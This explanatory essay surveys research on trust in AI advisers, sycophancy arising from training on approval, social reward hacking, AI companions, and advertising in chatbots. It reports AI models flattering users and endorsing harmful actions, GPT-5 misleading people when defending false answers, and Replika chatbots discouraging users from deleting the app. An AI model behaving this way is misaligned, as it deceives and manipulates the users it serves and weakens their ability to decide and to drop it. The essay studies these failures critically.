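People who can't check an adviser's accuracy have to judge it by something else, such as whether it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a contested subject, such as higher taxes on the rich or experiments on animals. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

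People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and found it more competent, warmer and more persuasive. Sharing their personality did not help. Extroverts and introverts trusted the extroverted model equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. Shared opinions had about three times as large an effect on trust as personality did, though the effect was still modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.22, on a scale where 1 would be a very strong relationship).

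People found the model that agreed with them more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to the one that disagreed. This is partly to be expected, because an adviser who already agrees has less to change.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a similar gap with financial advice. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug-company shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI defended a ranking the researchers had assigned beforehand, so moving towards it was no improvement. The AI adapted its manner to some participants' personalities, and for others it presented the same evidence in terms of their circumstances and values. The rest got both or neither.

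When the AI tailored its arguments to the person, 59.2 per cent of participants changed how they ranked the shares, compared with 35.0 per cent when it did not. Adapting its manner had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. People who got the tailored arguments did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, though they did say that it had influenced them more. Participants who had disagreed with the AI most tended to move furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had further to move, yet they rated it as less correct than others did. Tailoring did not change how likely people said they were to invest in the shares, which limits what the result implies about decisions with real money.

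A company that measured trust only by questionnaire would have missed this influence. Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour matters in practice here, because a personalised adviser can increase people's reliance without increasing their trust.

Some people don't want an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, when someone who puts family first had to choose between a promotion and time with their children, one adviser recommended family time because being there is how parents show care. Another also recommended family time, but because turning down the promotion would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money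 would provide for the children.

When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the one that shared their reasons but rejected their decision 40 per cent of the time, and the one that shared both 31 per cent of the time. However, the researchers did not ask people what they would actually do. They inferred each person's decision from a questionnaire about values, so some people may have preferred the promotion all along. The result therefore may not show that people want to be challenged by an adviser that shares their reasons.

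The preference faded when Park and colleagues asked about using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. This time people could also refuse all the advisers, and they did so 12 per cent of the time when the AI would only give advice, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. People seem warier of handing a decision to an AI than of listening to its opinion, although the tasks were hypothetical and the drafting tasks involved different situations from the others.

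### Personal advice

Nobody can tell the nurse the correct answer about the clinic, and whatever happens afterwards will have many causes. Personal advice is so far closer to the experiments without feedback, and people get a lot of it from chatbots. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey published by the price-comparison company Uswitch, found that 43 per cent of British adults had asked a chatbot about something personal. Almost half of those trusted its advice at least as much as a friend's or relative's. Nearly a quarter of AI users said incorrect advice had caused them a real problem. A company's press release is weak evidence for exact figures, and people may blame a chatbot for trouble they would have had anyway.

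The best evidence on what people do with such advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The trial used a representative British sample of 2,302 people, and those in the advice groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. About two weeks later, 75 per cent of them said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still about 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

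*People readily follow personal advice from AI* found no significant longer-term difference in well-being between people who had received advice from the AI and people who had only chatted casually with it.

Both numbers have limits. People reported their own compliance, and some will have followed advice to do what they had already planned. A few weeks is also a short time to judge a career change. If the nurse moved to the clinic, she might spend those weeks learning the new job. The trial does establish that most people will report acting on a chatbot's personal advice after one short conversation, with no sign of a benefit to weigh against the risk.

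Some evidence suggests that people consider the reasons an AI gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with a bad justification. This is mildly reassuring, but language models are good at justifying their answers, including false ones.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI-generated advice with the most popular human replies on Reddit, across two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the AI's advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But warm advice can be bad in a way that is hard for the recipient to notice.

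### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It follows fairly directly from the training on raters' choices described earlier.

Say that two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and that raters pick the agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. In the standard formula, the difference between the scores that the reward model gives the two answers is the logarithm of the odds:

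ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Agreement is now worth 0.20 points, so an honest answer scores higher only if it is better by more than that. Training then magnifies the preference. Suppose developers maximise the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model. The optimum multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by e raised to the power 0.20/β, which is about 7.4 when β is 0.1. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 88 per cent of the time, although raters only slightly preferred agreement. Actual training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but it pushes the model in that direction.

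In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a large set of human choices between answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The experiment by Eder and colleagues suggests that this can happen without raters being vain or careless, because people sincerely judge a model that shares their opinions to be more competent.

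A large-scale example began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

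Before release, the model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to please them.

### What agreeable advice does to people

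Sycophancy would matter less if people discounted it, as they might discount a shop assistant's compliments. Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues investigated whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first put sets of advice questions to 11 leading models, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault.

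The models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. On a set of Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a set of questions about harmful or illegal behaviour. Reddit's readers can be wrong about morals, and they may be harsher to a stranger than a friend would be, but that could hardly explain why the models endorsed so many harmful or illegal actions.

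Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people. Participants either read a reply to a written dilemma or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The replies were sycophantic for some participants and less so for others. Those who received sycophantic replies were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Giving the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference, which matches what Rahman and colleagues found about tone and content.

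The experiments measured what people intended to do, and someone who feels vindicated at first may still contact the other person days later. Longer studies are beginning to appear. According to *Tailored to you*, Ibrahim and colleagues found that exposure to sycophantic AI over time can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers also worry that sycophancy could lead doctors to confirm their first hunch about a diagnosis instead of looking further.

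In these experiments, people put more trust in the advice that served them worse. This is a more serious failure than the one Jones and colleagues observed, where trust was unrelated to quality when people got no feedback. It also gives companies an incentive to make their models sycophantic, because users rate sycophantic models higher and return to them more often.

Users can partly remedy this by turning statements into questions. The AI Security Institute suggests doing so because it found that emphatic statements elicit more sycophancy, as Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) reports. The nurse would do better to ask what could be said for and against the clinic than to announce that she has had enough of her hospital, though it is hard to phrase things that way at midnight after a quarrel.

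### Harm in real conversations

Experiments can show that sycophantic advice affects people, but not how often serious cases arise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a Claude model read and classify the conversations, after checking its judgements against human ones on a sample.

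They looked for "disempowerment", which they divided into types according to what the AI might distort. It might lead someone to believe false things about the world, for instance by agreeing that strangers are following them. It might replace the person's own value judgements by ruling on who in their life is "toxic". Or it might lead them to act against their own values, for instance by writing a message that they send to a partner word for word. The classifier rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment from none to severe.

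Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In the typical severe case, Claude supplied verdicts and scripts that the user had sought, rather than pushing them on a reluctant person.

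At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases daily. But the researchers measured only potential, and a transcript seldom shows what somebody did next or whether they would have believed the same thing anyway. The figures also describe only Anthropic's users, as classified by one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no obvious interest in publishing unflattering results about its own product, which makes the figures more credible.

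Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with potential for disempowerment than to others. When there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgement or sent what it had written, ratings fell below the average, and some users wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. Ratings didn't fall this way when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users still believed them. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings will mostly collect them before users feel any regret.

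### Newer models

Developers have worked on sycophancy since the withdrawn update, with some success by their own measures. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies on a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, released that August. In a harder test, the new models took over partway through real conversations in which older ones had already been sycophantic, and corrected course in only 10 to 37 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Each company designed its own tests, so the figures can't be used to compare the two companies' models.

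Outside researchers have seen part of the same change. Jones and colleagues compared matched conversations and found flattery in 40 per cent of those with GPT-4.5 and 8 per cent of those with GPT-5. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a company that reduces its model's flattery may find that people like its advice less.

People can misplace their trust in an AI adviser even when it flatters them less. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that opened with flattery was more likely to win the argument, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say it was the cause. GPT-5 used little flattery, but when they told it to defend a false answer, it made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 had. In the final conversations of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 talked 63 per cent of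 people out of a correct answer, though on average they had started out about 90 per cent sure.

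## How does a relationship with an AI differ from relying on a tool?

Most of the experiments on AI advisers lasted minutes. Suppose the nurse keeps writing to the same chatbot at midnight for a year. It has a record of her quarrels and her sister's name, and by spring she tells it things before she tells anyone else. Someone who uses a calculator knows what she wants from it, and using it doesn't change that, but a year of conversation may change what the nurse wants, including from the chatbot.

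Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that relationships with AI create a new problem for alignment. Drawing on the "computers are social actors" research, they name two conditions for people to respond to a technology as if it were somebody. It must give social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and it must seem to be the source of what it communicates, with a stable identity. Chatbots can meet both conditions. Heavy use doesn't explain the response, because people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, but a phone only carries messages between people. Nor does detailed knowledge of the user. Recommender systems, which choose videos or posts based on what a user has watched before, may capture a user's tastes very well, yet most people feel no closeness to them.

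### From separate conversations to a relationship

According to the social psychology that Kirk and colleagues cite, close relationships between people share three features. They are interdependent, because what each person does affects how things turn out for the other. They are irreplaceable, because the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one person's place. And they are continuous, because past interactions influence later ones.

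A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has little of this. Kirk and colleagues thought most chatbots were still like that when they wrote, but expected this to change as chatbots became personalised and able to act on a user's behalf. Memory is now an ordinary feature. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) listed more memory among the benefits of an $8-a-month subscription.

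The chatbot remembers the nurse's earlier conversations, so she can pick up where she left off. This also makes it harder to replace, since she would have to explain her whole year to a new one. Her messages shape its replies, which shape what she does next, so the two at least appear interdependent. If it also fills in her job applications and manages her calendar, she depends on it for practical help as well as company.

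Interdependence is the weakest part of the comparison, because nothing obviously goes well or badly for the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues accept this, but hold that the user's perception of a relationship matters and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant, since one-sided relationships between people also affect behaviour and well-being. Their view is reasonable if the question is what happens to the user, but it leaves out synthetic relationships in which the user feels no tie to the AI, and her preferences may change in those too.

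### Preferences that change along the way

Alignment researchers usually assume that a person has goals, that the system can learn them, and that the person's feedback shows whether it has succeeded. A relationship can change both the goals and the feedback. The nurse may come to want different things, and she may judge the same reply more kindly because she has grown fond of the system. Kirk and colleagues add that users might feel indebted to a system or want to please it. They therefore call for socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the relationship changes that person.

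Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already formalized part of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of a system that learns by reward, a fixed reward function scores each action. In their model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. The same action can then have two different scores depending on her state, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

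Under one policy for the midnight conversations, the chatbot listens for a while, suggests that the nurse ring her sister at the weekend, and encourages her to go to bed. Under the other, it keeps her talking and soothes her so well that after some weeks she prefers it to her sister. The scores below are invented. They measure how well each arrangement suits her, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Judged by her old preferences | Judged by her new preferences |
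|---|---|---|
| Chatbot serves her present preferences | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot changes her preferences | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| No chatbot | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose her score is also the chance that she gives a conversation a thumbs-up. If the developer compares long-term users of each policy, the first gets 70 per cent approval and the second gets 90 per cent. The 0.4 doesn't appear in the data, because by then the users under the second policy have lost their old preferences. A developer who trains on approval will therefore choose the second policy.

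The change takes time, so the second policy does worse at first. If it takes k conversations to change her, the second policy's total approval after n conversations is 0.4k + 0.9(n − k), compared with 0.7n for the first. The second is ahead when n is greater than 2.5k. If changing her takes 20 conversations, the second policy overtakes the first after 50. At one conversation a night, a developer who adds up approval over a month would keep the first policy, and one who adds it up over a year would switch to the second.

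Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores -100 points by his original preferences, but each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so the total is positive from the third video onwards. They also show that rewarding systems only for short-term results, as a safeguard, can backfire. Clickbait gets attention immediately but makes users distrust the recommendations later, which a short-term reward doesn't take into account.

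They compare the usual training on human ratings to a standard that counts only the person's final judgement. The comparison partly fits, since a flattering reply can sway the paid rater who judges it. But a rater who spends a minute on an exchange won't come to prefer the chatbot to her sister. The incentive in the nurse's case arises mainly when developers train on users' ratings or on how often users return.

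Her old preferences may not always be the right standard. Suppose she used to think it weak to ask for help, and the chatbot gradually persuades her to see a counsellor. The scores could be exactly the same as before, 0.4 by her old preferences and 0.9 by her new ones, but most people would now side with the new ones. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. The scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish growth from manipulation.

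Serving someone's original wishes doesn't guarantee a good result either. Another of their characters, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that measures success by whether he becomes a poet would push him into a life he comes to hate.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. One of their own proposals lets a system act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences she might come to have. In the table, this allows the first policy and rules out the second, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. But if the nurse, once her preferences had changed, would rather have no chatbot than one that keeps sending her to her sister, the first policy fails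 too and the system can do nothing. The rule would also forbid persuading her to see the counsellor. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can earn points for cleaning up the mess. Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social cues to gain short-term reward, such as longer chats or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. The chatbot's second policy would be an example if the nurse ended up worse off.

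Sycophancy is one form, and emotional pressure on users who try to leave is another. Kirk and colleagues report that chatbots made by Replika, an AI companion company, have directly discouraged people from deleting the app. They connect this with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without the system resisting. With a companion, the resistance may come from the user. The nurse may keep a chatbot that she thinks is bad for her because she would miss it, even if it never asks her to stay.

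Kirk and colleagues consider social reward hacking most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least learn to recognise a romance fraudster, while an effect that builds up over months is hard to notice. But some companies do seem to aim for attachment. Replika's chief executive described creating "something that is always there for you, that never criticises you" and asked how anyone could fail to fall in love with it.

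The definition is hard to apply. Long conversations can mean that a chatbot is exploiting someone's loneliness or that it is helping her through a divorce, and the time she spends doesn't show which. Someone also has to decide what her long-term well-being consists of, which again means choosing between her old and new preferences. The clearest cases are those in which a person's old and new preferences both count against the behavior, such as a user who never wanted to spend four hours a night with an AI companion and still doesn't want to, but keeps doing it.

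### Three conflicts within one person

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that arise within a single user, and link each to a basic psychological need.

Her present interests may conflict with her future ones. An assistant that does whatever she asks saves her effort now, but she may never learn to do the work herself, which matters for her need for competence. If the nurse has the chatbot write every difficult email to her manager, her emails improve but she gets no practice at handling him. Kirk and colleagues mention "friction by design", where designers make some kinds of help less convenient so that people keep their skills. Parents and teachers face the same choice, but children don't usually rate them after each refusal, as a user may rate a chatbot.

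The boundary between self and system matters for a user's autonomy. An assistant that knows her well could help her sort through hundreds of job advertisements according to her own priorities. But if it has also helped to form those priorities, it becomes hard to say whose choice she is making. Friends influence each other's priorities too, so whether the assistant's influence is acceptable depends on whether she can see it and argue with it, and whether it works through reasons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could offer relevant information and sound arguments if the user wants help to change.

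Relationships with AI may also compete with the human relationships that help meet people's need to belong. A companion can offer steady support to someone who has little of it elsewhere, but it may also be so easy to get along with that the user loses patience with people who disagree, arrive late or have problems of their own. Kirk and colleagues point to evidence that loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI, which could start a cycle if the attachment then leaves less time for people. That order also makes it hard to study how companions affect human relationships, since lonely people would have fewer human contacts whether or not they used one.

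### How it differs from friendship

*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) explains that a chatbot can feel like a friend because it talks in ordinary language, adapts to the conversation and often produces replies that sound supportive. The paper concludes that a chatbot is neither a true friend nor a moral agent. We can see several practical differences without settling what counts as a true friend.

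The user bears nearly all the vulnerability. When two friends exchange secrets, each has some reason to protect the other's. The nurse's chatbot has told her nothing that she could use against it, and it loses nothing if the friendship ends. This also benefits her, because she can message it at three in the morning, talk only about herself and stop writing for a month without hurting anyone's feelings.

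A company can also change or remove the AI that a user has a relationship with. Kirk and colleagues cite users who were heartbroken after a company changed its rules on sexual content, and others who grieved when a companion service closed. A human friend may also change or die, but a company can't change that friend's personality overnight for business reasons.

One AI system talks to a great many people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week. If a small change in its manner led one in a thousand of them to decide something differently, that would change 1.2 million decisions. A friend with odd views about marriage can mislead only a few people, and they have other friends who disagree with him.

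The company that provides the system may also have interests that conflict with the user's, and these may be harder to detect than a human friend's conflicts of interest. If a friend recommended the clinic and her husband was on its board, the nurse could probably find that out.

### The fake friend and its advertisers

*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the term "fake friend dilemma" for the possibility that a conversational agent exploits users' trust to pursue other objectives. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a condition in which people trust AI agents that appear supportive but pursue goals that conflict with those of the people using them. The four types of harm are covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. A nurse who confides in an AI gets better help the more she tells it, but what she tells it also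 makes her easier to exploit. For example, a short-staffed clinic would pay well to reach her just after she has written that she can't face another week at her hospital.

Schneier predicted in *AI and Trust* that companies would profit from people mistaking services for friends. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, but OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October, ads were reaching or about to reach users in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only users of the free and cheapest plans see the ads.

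Before the test, OpenAI published principles in which it promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to show conversations to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It said that ads in the test would not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that seemed to belong to children.

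If OpenAI keeps these promises, an ad under an answer is much like an ad beside a newspaper article. Outsiders could partly check the first promise by asking the same question many times with and without a relevant advertiser. The promise about time spent is harder for them to check, since it concerns what the company rewards in training. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The nurse's Friday message would be hard to classify, because it mentions a quarrel, a job and a sleepless night, and someone could reasonably file it under careers or mental health.

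Financial pressure may also weaken the principles. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, which would require growth of about 2.5 times every year. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave an annualised rate of $1 billion, well below the pace needed to meet the 2026 goal. OpenAI therefore has much to gain from more effective advertising, though these figures are not evidence that it has skewed its answers.

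The format is already becoming more conversational. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which people who click an ad can chat with an agent that represents the business. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that a free version uses the same kind of agent, which OpenAI builds from a business's instructions and product list. OpenAI keeps the transcripts and shows businesses only the themes of conversations. The label makes it clear to the nurse that she is talking to a seller's agent, which is more honest than a hidden recommendation. But the agent talks as fluently as the chatbot she confides in, and in the same app, so she may not distinguish between them.

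Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising. Its post *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers reward a company for keeping people in conversation, although the most useful conversation may be short. The argument is sound, but Anthropic benefits from making it and has left open the possibility of changing its policy. Subscriptions create a milder version of the same problem, because a company that relies on monthly payments also gains when customers find it hard to leave.

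Users' wariness gives only partial protection. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with ads inside chatbot replies, 22 participants said the ads had reduced their trust, but 120 tended to trust the chatbot because it was accurate and helpful. People also seem to look for the wrong sort of conflict of interest. The interviewees in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) were suspicious of paid placements, which they knew from search engines and social media, but much more neutral about the idea that Microsoft's AI might favour Microsoft's links.

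### Therapists, celebrities, pets and social media

None of these features is unique to AI, which raises the question of how different these relationships really are.

Therapy is one-sided. The client reveals her private life, while the therapist reveals little, takes a fee and aims to change how the client thinks or feels. Few people consider this exploitation. One-sidedness seems acceptable when somebody has taken on duties that match it. A therapist usually has professional training, a duty of confidentiality and a professional body that can hear complaints. A therapist also has a limited number of clients, and a good one works towards the day when the client no longer needs to come.

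Celebrities attract one-sided affection from millions. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "para-social interaction" for the intimacy that television viewers felt with performers they had never met. A presenter may also sell things to devoted viewers, but she says the same words to all of them and can't adjust her appeal to one who is awake and unhappy at midnight.

Relationships with pets suggest that a relationship can be worth having even if it is not between equals. People love their dogs and grieve for them, though a dog understands little of what they say. But unlike an AI, a dog has needs that get its owner out of the house, and it is at least as vulnerable to its owner as its owner is to it. A company also cannot change a dog's behavior the way it can change an AI's.

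Social media is the closest commercial comparison to chatbots. Its companies earn money from attention, adapt their products to each user, reach billions of people and influence what they want. Carroll and colleagues' mathematics applies equally to a video feed and a companion, so changing preferences can't be what sets chatbots apart. Kirk and colleagues argue that a chatbot differs from a feed because it is a social partner. People may spend hours on a feed, but they don't confide in it, feel grateful to it or worry about disappointing it.

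A relationship with an AI therefore differs in degree and in the features it combines. A companion chatbot can respond as personally as a therapist, reach as many people as a celebrity and serve a company with a social media firm's interests, but it does not automatically have a therapist's duties. This supports Kirk and colleagues' claim that such relationships need separate study, but not the stronger view that human experience offers no guidance. They also acknowledge that little is known, because most research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions.

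### When such a relationship is appropriate

A relationship with an AI can be good for someone without being a friendship. Kirk and colleagues think a well-made system could help people become more like who they want to be, and they ask whether a relationship supports competence, autonomy and human connection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* proposes a similar test, based on four values that make relationships between people appropriate: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. It also identifies four ways a relationship can go wrong. The relationship may harm the user directly, limit her personal development, exploit her emotional dependence, or make her depend on the system in practical ways when the developer has not adequately committed to her needs.

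These criteria apply to particular relationships, not to relationships with AI in general. If the nurse uses the midnight conversations to calm down, sleeps better and then talks to her manager, the chatbot has probably benefited her and left her more capable. If she instead stops ringing her sister, and the company raises the price once she can't do without the chatbot, the relationship fails on flourishing and care, though she may enjoy the conversations just as much. Even with a pleasant and honest chatbot, the relationship can fail on care if the company closes the service after she has organised her working life around it.

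The values can conflict. A chatbot that refuses to talk after midnight may promote her flourishing but restrict her autonomy, and she might reasonably resent it. Setting the limit herself would make a difference, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the problem entirely. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. If the assistant follows her earlier instruction, it overrides her current request.

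Kirk and colleagues also want systems to help people recognise patterns in a relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. This is a better test than asking whether the nurse is satisfied, because it requires her to know what the system does and why. But a year of midnight conversations may have changed how she reflects, so the test isn't independent of the relationship. Her sister, who knew her before the conversations began, might notice things that neither the nurse nor the company's ratings would reveal.

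## What happens to people who grow attached to AI companions?

A year of midnight conversations might leave someone like the nurse lonelier or better off, and we can't tell which just by thinking about what friendship is. Since 2025 researchers have run several large experiments on the question. They measure outcomes that people often lump together: whether users like an AI companion, whether they want more of it, how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with other people. They also measure emotional dependence, which means needing an AI system for comfort so much that its absence causes distress or the rest of one's life suffers. One of these can rise while another falls; for example, someone may enjoy a companion less each week but miss it more.

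### How many people use AI for company?

Estimates range from under 1 per cent to about three-quarters. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how they use chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults a similar question before starting a trial. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media.

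Companies can also count conversations. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classified a sample drawn from about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations.

| Group | Use of AI | Share |
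|---|---|---|
| US adults (Pew Research Center) | Companionship, ever | 4% of people |
| US adults (Pew Research Center) | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% of people |
| US adults under 30 (Pew Research Center) | Emotional support or advice, ever | 20% of people |
| UK adults (Kirk and colleagues) | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% of people |
| UK adults (Kirk and colleagues) | The same, daily | 4% of people |
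| US teenagers (Common Sense Media) | An AI companion, ever | About 75% of people |
| Claude users (Anthropic) | Companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% of conversations |
| ChatGPT users (Zhao and colleagues) | Relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |

Much of the gap arises because surveys measure the share of people who seek comfort, while logs measure the share of conversations that involve it. For example, if 1,000 users each have 100 conversations a month, and 100 of those users seek comfort in five of their conversations, then 10 per cent of users seek comfort but only 0.5 per cent of conversations (500 of 100,000) involve it. Pew's figures and Anthropic's could therefore both be right.

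The results also depend on how the question is worded. Pew asked about companionship and emotional support separately, while the British survey combined them with social interaction. Common Sense Media's definition of a companion covered ChatGPT if a teenager used it as one, and only about a third of the teenagers said they used companions for social interaction or relationships. A separate Pew survey found that 12 per cent of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 per cent for casual conversation (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

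Logs also have limitations. Anthropic's figures leave out companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose users are most likely to want company. Someone may also start with a practical question and stay to talk. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's observation that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship.

People don't describe their own use consistently either. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12 per cent named companionship as their main motive, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 244 who donated their transcripts, more than 80 per cent of chat sessions centred on emotional and social support. Those volunteers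 may not be typical, but asking only for people's main motive will probably miss a lot of companionship use.

Strong attachment is much rarer than use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that was still about 1.2 million people.

### Do companions cause loneliness?

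Surveys often find that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier than other people. Lonely people may seek out companions, companions may make people lonelier, or both.

Even if AI companions have no effect on loneliness, it can be much more common among users than non-users because lonely people are more likely to use them. If 30 of 100 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion, then 15 of the 22 users are lonely (68 per cent), compared with 15 of the 78 non-users (19 per cent). If the companions then ended five users' loneliness, 45 per cent of users would still be lonely, and a survey comparing them with non-users would make the companions look harmful even though they had helped.

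Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use predicted loneliness, but use itself did not directly predict it. In the Character.AI survey, intense use was linked to lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially those who had come for companionship. People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people is usually linked to feeling better. But people in trouble have more to confide, so this doesn't show that confiding in a chatbot harmed them.

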